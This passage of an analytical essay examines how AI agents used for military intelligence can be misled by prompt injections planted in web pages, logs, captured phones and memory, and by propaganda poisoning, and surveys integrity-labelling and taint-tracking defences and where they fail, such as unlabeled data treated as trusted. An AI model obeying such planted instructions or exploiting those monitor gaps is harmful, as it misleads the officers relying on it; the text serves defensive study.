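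Site operators had placed about 80% of the crawl's injections on their own pages, mainly to annoy, detect or turn away the programs that collect web text for AI companies. Across the whole collection, Khodayari and colleagues counted 8,894 injections meant to disrupt, mostly by making a model produce garbage. They counted 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 meant to expose bots, and only 13 meant to extract secrets. Some injections were counted under more than one purpose.

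The 1,521 injections meant to manipulate reputations are closer to the danger facing an AI agent that does intelligence work. They tell models to recommend a product, give a favourable review or treat one site as the authority on its subject. These are instructions about what to believe, so an agent that obeys one also ends up believing something false.

About 87% of all the injections were invisible to a human visitor, so an analyst who opens the same page to check the agent's reading may not see the text that misled it.

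The count is best treated as a minimum, and it is least complete for the sources an intelligence agent would read. Common Crawl has little from social media feeds or pages behind a login. The search phrases could miss injections in languages other than English, and the crawl would miss instructions that a site shows only to AI visitors. The number of injections may also be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

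The researchers gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary each time. The models obeyed in 3.9% of the plain-text trials and less often in the other formats, partly because long raw pages made some models fail outright. In six trials the model pointed out the injection but still complied. The trials tested only summarization, and the models had no tools or other means of acting.

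Makers of malicious software have also tried to deceive the AI systems that inspect it. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing text meant to persuade an AI analyst that the file was harmless. The text failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tried it on, and the sample looked like a prototype.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested such text in a simulation. The attacker planted it in network logs, and an AI tool retrieved some of the entries and summarised them for a security team. The attack counted as successful if the summary directed staff to the attacker. It succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), but the rate varied widely. It succeeded about 60% of the time with one poisoned entry among ten, but never with one among 50, although the tool retrieved the poisoned entry every time.

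All five models were small, open and well behind the current leaders, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a system the Pentagon might buy would perform. The pattern is more worrying, because the attack worked best when an agent searched a large collection and read only the few relevant items. An agent looking for rocket launchers will do the same with a phone that holds thousands of messages. The attack also needed no dangerous tool, since its only aim was a misleading summary. Even the draft summary at level 0 can do harm if a tired officer acts on it.

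There is less public evidence of hostile states planting instructions for military agents. Current and former officers told Defense News that adversaries were likely to do it, and one veteran of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit compared a hijacked assistant to a spy in the ranks. The specific attacks in that report were ones researchers had discovered in commercial products. An instruction planted on a captured phone might stay secret for years.

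### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-documented campaign by a state's supporters tries to make machines believe its claims. In February 2024 a French government agency exposed a group of more than 190 websites, now known as the Pravda network, that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model whose developers filter out such propaganda, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anybody seems to read the sites. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the intended readers were chatbots.

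NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an April 2025 audit of four chatbots, disputes that figure. It faults NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In the audit's own test, 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another small share cited the network's sites without endorsing the claim.

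The audit attributes chatbots' references to Pravda sites to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only unreliable sources. Nearly all the references came in answer to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. If the audit is right, the network hasn't corrupted the models, and most people will never ask a question that leads a chatbot to its articles.

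That is some comfort to ordinary users, but very little to an intelligence agency, because much of the work that agencies want AI agents to do lies in data voids. For example, no newspaper has covered the narrow question of whether there is a launcher at a particular farm. The only people who have written about it are a few villagers, the owner of the phone and possibly the enemy.

More recent tests that target such gaps give much higher figures. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) put questions about poorly covered topics to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers. Those shares are well above the audit's 5%, but GDI chose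 topics that it already knew lacked reliable coverage.

One of GDI's questions, which a military analyst might ask, was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked eight times, gave four kinds of answer, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Someone who asked only once could not have known which kind they had got.

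GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites on a matched set of 34 questions. The sites almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim didn't fall (10 without the block, 13 with it). The sample is too small to prove much. Still, if other sites have copied a false story, it can remain available after its source is blocked, and the agent may then find it on a more reputable site.

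*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) complicates both explanations. The paper analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 4.0% for answers in Latvian. But the Pravda network supplied only 1% of those hostile citations, far less than Russia's openly official media. The citations were also most common on well-documented topics, where there was no void to fill, and the answers were generally factual. The language of the question mattered more than any covert campaign, which is a problem for an agent that has to search in the enemy's language.

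Propaganda can also reach a model before anyone gives it a task. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, which many developers use as training data, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda items by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had absorbed them, because the large open model it used was trained too early. That model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so a model doesn't necessarily learn everything in the archive. This is a problem for Biba's scheme because somebody rates the finished model at level 2, although it learned from text that anyone could have written. The no-read-down rule can't undo that, since the monitor starts only when the agent does.

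Experiments with invented threat reports suggest that human reviewers are a weak safeguard against false evidence. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Priyanka Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake descriptions of cyberattacks. When they added these to a database that security software consults, it began to return wrong conclusions. Cybersecurity professionals were about as likely to accept the fakes as the genuine descriptions. Current models write far better than GPT-2. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) adds that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, so both may reason from the same corrupted information. An officer who checks the agent's nomination against the two public posts would be relying on the same false information as the agent.

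### How little anyone has tested verification

Researchers have mostly studied whether AI can collect and analyse open-source material, and have paid much less attention to whether it can tell when the material is false. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that verification, reporting and decision support were among the neglected stages. They also found no standard benchmark for comparing systems. They selected the studies by hand, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set, and neither set would include classified work.

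Even simple errors have rarely been measured. More than twenty of the studies name hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system did it. Its figure of 4% came from favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Hallucination is also easier to catch than a false document, because a checker can compare the agent's summary with the documents it read. An accurate summary of a false document will pass that check.

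Test design also affects results. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two evaluations of cybersecurity knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. In a test modelled on analysts' work, which involves sorting a stream of reports, searching further and writing up the result, no model did the harder parts acceptably.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification. This division makes sense if the analysts have time and some source the enemy didn't write, but it doesn't measure how well the agent itself resists deception. The survey found that researchers had tested agentic systems only in benign conditions, so none of those agents had faced a source prepared to fool it.

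## What an integrity label on a document should record

Lee's lost order, which was true, and the letters on the corpse, which were lies, both get level 0 because that label records only that an enemy could have written them. Biba's label instead records how much damage sabotaging the item would do. Designers of secure AI agents usually record who could have written or altered the item, while intelligence officers grade how reliable its source is and how credible its content is. An agent needs all three for different purposes, and it becomes unsafe when one is used in place of another.

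### The NATO grading scale

Intelligence officers in NATO countries grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the content. The system goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes the version the US Army used.

| Reliability of the source | Accuracy of the information |
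|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number, which NATO now calls credibility, depends on how well this report fits everything else the officer knows. Low numbers are good here, unlike the integrity levels in the example, where 2 is the most trusted. F and 6 mean only that the officer has nothing to go on, so they aren't the worst grades. For example, the phone of a prisoner nobody had heard of gets an F, even if its owner was candid.

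Army doctrine told officers to judge the two scales independently. To find out whether they did, Samet tested 37 captains who were finishing the Army's course for intelligence officers. Each captain saw one half of a grade and estimated how likely each possible value of the other half was. Ten captains answered as if the letter gave no information about the number. The other 27 expected the two to match, so that a C source would most often come with a 3. When Samet asked them directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

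Grades given in the field vary little. In an Army exercise that Samet cites from a 1968 report, matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all grades, and B2 alone made up 74%. A reader learns very little about a report from a grade that about three-quarters of reports share.

Samet partly excuses the officers, and I think rightly so.

A reader who knows nothing about a report except its source can only expect it to be as accurate as that source usually is. Good sources send more true reports, so the ratings of source and report will be correlated even when an officer judges each carefully.

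The captains also disagreed about what the words mean. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true ranged from 40% to 80%, as did their estimates for a "possibly true" report. They agreed much more on the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains.

Samet had the captains assign a probability to each of the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. Even the worst combination, E5, averaged 14%, above the earlier threshold of one in ten for the drone flight. Only A1 (96%) and B1 (92%) averaged above the threshold of nine in ten for the nomination.

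The top number is also the easiest for an enemy to fake. The message about the farm seems to deserve a 1 because two public posts agree with it. When the captains saw a 1 with no letter beside it, they put the chance of truth at 93% on average. But if the same people wrote the message and both posts, the posts don't confirm the message. Samet raises this problem too, asking what a 1 is worth when a few sources corroborate each other on a highly improbable claim.

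A false 1 matters more if readers pay most attention to the number. When Samet's captains had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) reports the same preference in experiments with intelligence officers and notes that it contradicts NATO doctrine. It proposes a formal system that starts from credibility and then adjusts for the source. Other recent experiments found that analysts gave the two scales about equal weight for most purposes, so the preference may depend on the task.

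### American rules on describing sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wants analysts to describe their sources in words. The first tradecraft rule in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) is that a finished analysis must properly describe the quality and credibility of what it is based on. The document also assigns percentage ranges to words about likelihood, so "likely" means 55–80%. These ranges remove some of the vagueness Samet found, but they apply to the analyst's conclusions, not to the descriptions of sources.

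A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists what a description of a source may cover, including its access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible denial and deception (an enemy's efforts to hide the truth or plant a falsehood). A source can be as small as a quotation or a tweet. Analysts should cite the most original source they can use, so three websites that copied one villager's post count as one source. They must keep a record of anything that might change or vanish, such as a web posting, for at least a year.

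In urgent cases, including time-sensitive military operations, an agency may issue an analysis without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. That is reasonable for a paper that a person will read and question, but an AI agent that tasks a drone within seconds would act long before the sourcing arrived.

A newer standard, from December 2024, covers how to cite public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that the standard also tells officers how to cite AI-generated material and asks agencies to limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. An agent that passes on every post it finds would not meet that request.

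### Labels that list the possible writers

A security label on an agent's input usually records something narrower than any of these grades. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to everything an agent handles. The simplest integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. A richer one lists the people who could have written the item.

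Write W(x) for the possible writers of x. If an agent computes z from x and y, then

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

Costa and colleagues give the example of one document that A, B and C can write to and another that B, C and D can write to. Anything made from both, such as the two texts joined together, has the label

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

because any of the four could have contributed to it. The set can only grow as the agent combines more material, and a larger set means less trust.

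These sets can be turned into the numbered levels of the rocket-launcher example. Give each writer w a trust level t(w), and let an item's level be that of its least trusted possible writer:

il(x) = min { t(w) : w ∈ W(x) }

When the agent combines documents x and y into a document z, the least trusted source of z is the least trusted source of either document, so il(z) = min(il(x), il(y)). For example, if the agent combines a level-1 database clerk's entry with a level-0 public post, the result is at level 0.

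The set includes information that the number omits. If W(x) and W(y) overlap, one person could have written both items, and their agreement may be worthless as confirmation. That warning would have been useful for the phone and the two posts. But anybody can write a public post, so the sets for any two public posts overlap and the warning applies to every such pair. Items whose sets don't overlap may still not be independent, since two people can agree to tell the same lie.

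Someone still has to decide who counts as a possible writer. Seip and colleagues, whose October 2026 system operates a computer by looking at its screen, treat part of a page as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can influence what it displays, even without typing it. The time printed on a forum post is untrusted because the user chose when to post, while the word "created" in front of it is trusted because the site always prints it. This definition marks some harmless items as untrusted, such as a count of open issues, but people and models can apply it consistently because they don't have to guess which items are dangerous.

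The definition works because the agent visits only sites that its user has approved. But an agent doing intelligence work will often read sites run by the enemy. The operator of a hostile defence ministry's website controls every word on it, so all of it should be at level 0. For this work, the test has to be whether anyone outside a named list of trusted people could have changed the item.

### Where the three kinds of label disagree

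The table applies each kind of label to three items. The grades are invented, but an officer could plausibly have given them.

| Item | Damage if someone corrupted it | Possible writers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine enemy order, checked by cavalry | Very high: a campaign depends on it | Enemy headquarters | B1 |
| A friendly patrol's report that quotes a public post | Moderate | The patrol; for the quotation, anyone | B2 for what the patrol saw, F6 for the quotation |
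| A planted message about a launcher at a farm | Very high once a nomination rests on it | The phone's owner, contacts and anyone who handled it | F1, because two posts agree with it |

The captured order was written by the enemy, but it is excellent evidence because it was addressed to the enemy's own generals. By Biba's measure, the captured copy also deserves a high integrity level, since a forger who altered it could wreck the campaign. An agent that took this level to mean the content was safe would be relying on text the enemy wrote.

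A single integrity label causes trouble when a friendly report quotes enemy text. Suppose a patrol describes fresh tracks on the farm road and then quotes an enemy post about the launcher. If the whole report carries the patrol's label, the post gets the same integrity level as the patrol's own observation. FIDES can avoid this by labelling each field of a structured record separately, which works if the report form has a separate field for quotations. It doesn't work if the patrol writes "tracks on the road, and locals say there is a launcher", because nothing marks where the patrol's own knowledge ends. The only safe label for that sentence is the union of both sets of writers, so the patrol's observation falls to level 0 along with the rumour.

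A captured laptop has the same problem on a larger scale. It may hold the owner's notes, a cousin's letters, downloaded news, a software company's help files and a stolen copy of the army's own plans. Specialists who copy the drive can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If the hash still matches a month later, nobody has changed the copy since they made it. This rules out the people who handled the copy as possible writers, but it doesn't show who wrote the files before the capture. The author names and dates stored in the files don't show this reliably either, because the owner could have edited them. A valid digital signature is better evidence, since it narrows the possible writers to people who had the key. If an order was signed with an enemy headquarters' key, the signature makes the order more believable, but its integrity level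 stays at 0.

### Which label should limit actions and which should inform belief

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes whether a piece of information influenced a decision from whether it supports that decision as evidence. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

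Anyone who can influence what an agent reads could hijack it, so the label that limits the agent's actions should list everyone who could have written any part of the document. An intelligence grade is unsuitable because an enemy can earn a good one. Spy services have long had double agents pass on true but harmless information until the other side trusts them, and an enemy could do the same with a social media account for a year before planting an instruction in it. The account would have earned its B rating, but the rating would not protect the agent. A list of possible writers would still include the enemy, however reliable the account had been.

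How far to believe a document depends on how well it is supported, and the list is a poor guide to that. If McClellan had relied on it, he would have treated Lee's order like an anonymous rumour. The grade is more useful, along with a written description of the source's access and motives. The grade can still be wrong, as it was when German intelligence judged the letters on the corpse to be authentic.

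Biba's measure of damage belongs on the labels of things an agent can change, such as target nominations, because it does not show whether a captured message is hostile or whether it is true.

A label made for one of these jobs can fail at another. For example, Seip and colleagues' system lets its planning model read short items that match fixed patterns, such as prices, dates and counts, even from otherwise untrusted parts of a page, because they have no room for an instruction. This is sensible protection against hijacking, but a count such as "6 launchers" may still be a lie.

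### Who assigns the first label

Biba's theorem that information can't move upward takes the starting labels as given. If someone labels an enemy message level 2, it can reach a target nomination without any later step breaking the rules. The person or program that assigns the first labels therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, the part of a system whose failure can break the security guarantee even if everything else works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found the assignment of first labels under-specified in every system it surveyed, and expects deployments to fail at this step.

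Pasted text is easily mislabeled. Agent systems usually treat the user's own messages as trusted. If the analyst copies a post into the request and asks "Is this right?", the post gets the analyst's label, and so does any hidden text in it that the analyst never saw.

A missing label can do the same damage. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label. Suppose a technician loads the phone's messages through a new tool that doesn't attach labels. The agent reads them, stays at level 2 and nominates the farm. The monitor blocks nothing, and its log records only reads of trusted data. If unlabeled data defaults to level 0 instead, the agent can no longer nominate after reading the messages, so somebody complains and the technician fixes the tool.

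Labels are especially likely to be lost when documents move between networks. ODNI's sourcing directive lets an agency alter or remove source details in a sanitised copy, so an AI agent can receive a report that still has its friendly letterhead but no sign that half of it came from a captured phone.

In Seip and colleagues' system, marking an untrusted item as trusted breaks the guarantee, while hiding a trusted item only makes the agent less useful. The system therefore hides the whole screen and reveals only what its rules mark as trusted. A language model proposes the rules from the page's structure, with the text removed so that it cannot influence them. A later check against the real text can remove an item's trusted label but cannot add one. In their tests with one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, the system exposed none of the untrusted free text. An earlier method, which looks for untrusted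 parts and hides those, left 44.1% of it visible.

Those tests used ordinary websites and office programs, whose layout shows which parts the operator controls. A captured phone has no such layout, but its label can be simpler. In FIDES, a label on a record covers everything inside it, so one level-0 label on the whole phone covers every message, including those in unopened folders.

Intelligence grades need a trustworthy author as well. No officer has time to grade thousands of messages, so agencies will be tempted to let the agent do it. But a model has to read a message to grade it, and the message may contain an argument for grading it A1. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, a model's output takes on the labels of everything in its context, so the agent's grade for the phone is itself level-0 information. It can go in the draft summary, where an officer may find it useful, but it can't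 justify the nomination.

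## Letting the agent read and lowering its level

Once somebody labels the phone level 0, the agent's owners can either forbid it to open the phone or let it read and restrict what it does afterwards. Biba's low-water mark policy takes the second approach by lowering a reader to the level of whatever it has read. Several agent defences published since 2025 start from this rule, partly because nobody has to know in advance what the agent will need to read.

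### The taint-tracking loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues describe the simplest version of the loop before adding anything that hides text from the model. The software around the model keeps the conversation so far and a single label for all of it, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted).

1. The software puts the developer's instructions and the user's request into the conversation. Both normally carry T.
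2. It sends the whole conversation to the model, and the model's reply takes the conversation's label. The reply may depend on only one message, but nobody can reliably tell which, so the software assumes that it depends on all of them.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments carry the same label. For a consequential tool, such as one that sends email or moves money, the policy requires T on every part.
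4. If the call breaks the policy, the software refuses it. Otherwise it runs the tool, and labels the result U if the call, an argument or any data the tool may have read was U. Whatever the tool writes gets the same label.
5. The result joins the conversation. If the result is U, the whole conversation becomes U and stays U until the run ends. The loop then returns to step 2.

A refusal ends the run in the formal version, but in the tests the software reported the refusal to the model and let it try something else.

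Costa and colleagues order their labels the opposite way from Biba. They put trusted data at the bottom (T ⊑ U) and combine two labels by taking the higher, so T ⊔ U = U. Biba puts trusted data at the top and takes the lower, so min(2, 0) = 0. Both rules give a mixture the label of its least trusted part. The inverted order is convenient because the same operation also works for secrecy, where a text made from a public source and a secret one should take the higher label. But readers can easily mistake a label near the top of the FIDES order for a sign of trust.

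In the rocket-launcher example, the first message from the phone lowers the conversation from level 2 to level 0. From then on, the software refuses the database entry, the drone tasking and the nomination, and allows only the draft summary. It would do the same if the message were a reminder to buy bread, because a message's label depends only on who could have written it.

In return, nothing the agent reads on the phone can cause any of those three actions during that run, however cleverly the enemy words it. The rule only blocks actions, so a planted note can still persuade the agent to leave the farm out of its summary. The rule also gives the enemy an easy way to stop the agent from taking those actions, because a nonsense post that mentions the village lowers the agent's level as far as a skilful injection would.

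### How soon the agent falls

An office assistant mostly reads its own company's files, so one might hope that it would rarely fall. Suppose that a share u of the items it reads are untrusted, and that they turn up independently of each other. The chance that it is still at its starting level after n reads is

(1 − u)ⁿ

If 5% of items are untrusted, the agent has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of keeping its level through 40 reads, and by the fourteenth read it is more likely than not to have dropped. To give it a 90% chance of lasting 40 reads, its owners would have to cut the untrusted share to about one item in 380. Real untrusted items come in clumps, such as a folder of outside email, so in some runs the agent would read none of them, while in others it would drop at once. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent running this plain loop could finish 98.8% of banking tasks without the check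 and 37.5% with it.

If an agent reads only open-source or captured material, u is 1 and the chance is zero after the first read. The only benefit of starting such an agent above level 0 is that, before that read, it can take trusted actions that need nothing from the phone.

Low labels also spread between agents. If the agent that read the phone saves its notes, the notes are at level 0, and any other agent that opens them drops to level 0 too. If ten agents each read four items and write them up in a shared notebook, the chance that the notebook is still clean is the same 13%, because the group has made 40 reads.

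Searches can have a similar effect, since a result's label in FIDES covers everything the tool may have read. Suppose an archive holds a thousand vetted reports and one public post. If the search tool labels its results for the archive as a whole, every search lowers the agent's level. Labeling each record separately avoids this, but somebody then has to attach and maintain the labels.

### Programs that lock themselves out

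The low-water mark was tried earlier on ordinary computers. Fraser's *LOMAC* (2001) presented an add-on for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The project's web page, NAI Labs' *LOMAC*, describes it as a simple form of Biba's low-water mark model. The add-on protected critical programs and files from viruses, Trojan horses and hostile remote users.

Earlier systems with mandatory access rules had worked in demonstrations but were not widely adopted. *LOMAC* suggests this was probably because they broke existing software or made extra work for administrators. Fraser therefore designed LOMAC to run with existing programs and to need no site-specific configuration.

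Compatibility is hard to achieve under this policy because, as Biba warned, a program can lose write access to its own files by reading something untrusted. Operating-system researchers call this self-revocation. Few programs are written to handle it, since programmers usually assume that a program can keep writing to a file it has opened for writing.

An agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it makes a level-1 database entry saying that a search of the district is under way, and then opens the phone. It can no longer add what it found to the entry or even mark the search as finished. Other agents will still see a search in progress until somebody with a higher level corrects the entry.

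There is little evidence of how well users tolerate LOMAC. Nobody had run a formal usability study by 2001. *LOMAC* reports anecdotal evidence, including that the chief scientist of NAI Labs ran the system on a workstation but had to turn it off in January 2001 while Fraser fixed a serious bug.

The policy suits a personal computer better than an intelligence agent. Few programs on a personal computer need both to read from the internet and to change system files, so a web browser can stay at a low level without users noticing. The agent in the example, however, has to read the phone and then act on what it has read.

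### Lowering only part of the system

*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a system, ELBA, that applies the rule more finely. The model works by writing short programs, and an existing software library keeps a running label for each program and blocks any write the label doesn't permit. A model that reads untrusted data drops to the privilege of that data's source, so an agent that reads a level-1 clerk's note would fall only to level 1 and could still send the drone.

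Reading happens in sub-agents, which are fresh calls to the model with their own instructions. A parent can run a sub-agent in a sealed computation, where the sub-agent reads, drops to a lower level, and keeps using whatever tools that level allows. In the example, a sub-agent could read the phone and write the draft summary while its parent stayed at level 2. If the parent looks at the result, for instance to find out about the farm, its own level falls to 0.

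The researchers tested ELBA on the part of AgentDojo that imitates the office chat program Slack. All four models resisted every ordinary injection even with the policy switched off, so those injections could not show whether the policy worked. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained the attack, they deleted the sub-agent's real task and left only that input, so that it carried out the attacker's orders.

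Without the policy, between 16% and 42% of these forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded. This is a stronger test than most because its result doesn't depend on the models being hard to fool. The policy also reduced the share of tasks finished, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that when an agent is blocked because of low trust, no further reading will clear the block. The agent's level is a running minimum, so new material can lower it but never raise it. This matters for intelligence work, where the natural response to a doubtful message is to look for better sources. An agent at level 0 would stay there even after reading a hundred vetted reports that confirm the launcher's position.

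APPA therefore works out how a call would change the agent's label before running it. An agent about to open the phone is told that its level will drop, and it must accept this or find another way, such as creating a temporary copy of itself. The copy starts with the same conversation and level and reads the phone, and only the copy's level drops. It can return an answer in a form its parent fixed beforehand, such as yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list. It cannot return free text, so none of the enemy's words enter the parent's conversation.

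The answer stays untrusted unless the owners have decided in advance to accept answers of that form. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a hijacked copy can still return a false answer that fits the form. Throwing the copy away doesn't undo anything it did in the outside world.

The agent can also ask for a ruling, in which an outside authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) approves one exact call without changing the agent's level. An officer could approve a flight to the farm's grid reference, but the agent would need another ruling for its next flight.

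These exits make a large difference. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office jobs, agents guarded by APPA finished 88% to 90% of their runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With permissive policies, the agents finished only slightly more, 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. Removing the suggested remedies lowered one model's score from 88% to 35%, and removing only the temporary copies lowered it to 56.5%.

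Bench-Corp was a favourable test, because its jobs were designed to exercise this kind of recovery. On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark, APPA also stopped every attack, but its agents finished between 64% and 77% of their tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that takes only a ticket number, a severity rating and the affected component from an untrusted web page. These answers fit a fixed form well, as does a grid reference, but an analyst will also want to know who sent the message and whether to believe it.

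### Labels that outlast a session

Many agents save notes for later runs, and a note's label is lost if it isn't saved too. Suppose an agent reads the phone on Monday and saves "launcher at the farm". On Tuesday a fresh agent starts at level 2 and looks up the note. If the note was saved without its label, the new agent treats the enemy's level 0 message as level 2 information.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores a label with every saved result and restores it whenever a later request retrieves the result. The planning model sees a description of each saved item but never its contents, and it must write the whole plan before any tool runs. A checker then rejects the plan if low-integrity data would reach a tool that requires higher-integrity data.

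The check covers decisions as well as copied values. Suppose the plan is to send the drone to a grid reference that the user typed, but only if the phone's contents include a mention of a launcher. Every step that depends on that condition takes the phone's level, so the checker rejects the flight even though the user supplied the destination. It does so because an enemy might have used the phone's contents to control whether the drone flies.

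Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and again after splitting each task into two to five linked requests. Turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks finished from 53.0% to 29.0% for single requests, and from 62.5% to 35.3% for linked ones. In the single-request tests, about half of the runs ended when the checker rejected the plan. They regard this loss as inherent in strict integrity, since many legitimate jobs consist of acting on outside information.

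The same tests provide little evidence of how much protection the labels give. Even with the checks off, attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs, partly because the planner never saw the hostile text. Girrens and Wang concede that their attack barely tests delayed attacks, in which planted material stays in memory until a later request.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also keeps outside material in memory untrusted, but lets it regain trust one value at a time. The agent first gets only a handle, a reference that it can pass around but not read. To use the value, the agent must send it through a gate, where a person or another model sees the exact text and accepts or rejects it. Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement and have checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

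Their action integrity theorem covers sensitive tools. Every argument that reaches one is either something the user typed or something the gate accepted, character for character, for that particular tool. Their reasoning integrity theorem covers everything else the agent does. Let DT(ρ) be everything the gate displays during a run ρ, together with its decisions, and let Beh(ρ) be the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Take two runs that start in the same state and have the same typed input, timing and random choices, but whose untrusted memories may be completely different. Then

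DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

An enemy can therefore influence the agent through its memory only by way of something that the gate displays.

The gate can accept a false value, because Jiang and colleagues define trust by where a value came from and who authorised its use, not by whether it is correct. Once accepted for a tool, a value can also be reused with that tool at any time and for any purpose. If an officer accepts the farm's grid reference for the drone tool on Monday, the agent can send another drone there on Friday without asking, even if the launcher left on Tuesday.

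How much performance drops depends on what operates the gate. Jiang and colleagues used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an attack in an agent's memory for a later session to trigger. With a gate that always decided correctly, four models averaged between 89% and 97% across seven memory skills. With small models at the gate, the averages ranged from 71% to 87%. No attack succeeded in either case, and at most 10% succeeded when the gate accepted everything. GPT-5.4 with an unprotected search memory scored 99% but let a fifth of the attacks through.

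### Whether labels can follow meaning

A reminder to buy bread lowers the agent's level because the software treats every later action as dependent on everything the agent has read. A finer method would lower the level of only those actions that the phone had influenced. Costa and colleagues mention research that identifies which messages affected a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. Influence is hard to trace, however, because a model can paraphrase a planted message, or choose a tool because of it, without copying any of its words.

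*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 scenarios to test how well software can trace such influence. Outside content reaches or steers a sensitive action in half of them but not in the rest, although the agent may still have read something on the same topic. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, checks the record of a run after it has finished, looking first for copied text and then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside content had been neutral. It also carries labels across sessions.

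NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. It caught every influence that could be detected from copied text alone, 75 of the 85 that required comparing meanings, and 37 of the 40 in which the content had only steered a decision. Most of its misses involved repeated paraphrasing or a long route through memory.

Cai and colleagues compare this with a version of FIDES that found only 108 of the influences and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is unfair to the FIDES loop. Their version looked for known paths between tools, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks. The loop that Costa and colleagues describe marks everything the model produces after an untrusted read, so within one session it can't miss a paraphrase or a steered decision. However, it raises false alarms because it also marks later actions that the untrusted text didn't influence.

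NeuroTaint only audits, so an officer could use it afterwards to learn that the phone had influenced a nomination, but it wouldn't have stopped the nomination. Using it to decide which actions to allow would be risky. If the monitor let the agent keep level 2 whenever NeuroTaint found no influence, about one real influence in 15 would get through, assuming NeuroTaint missed them as often as it did on the benchmark. An enemy would also have a reason to look for wording that NeuroTaint misses.

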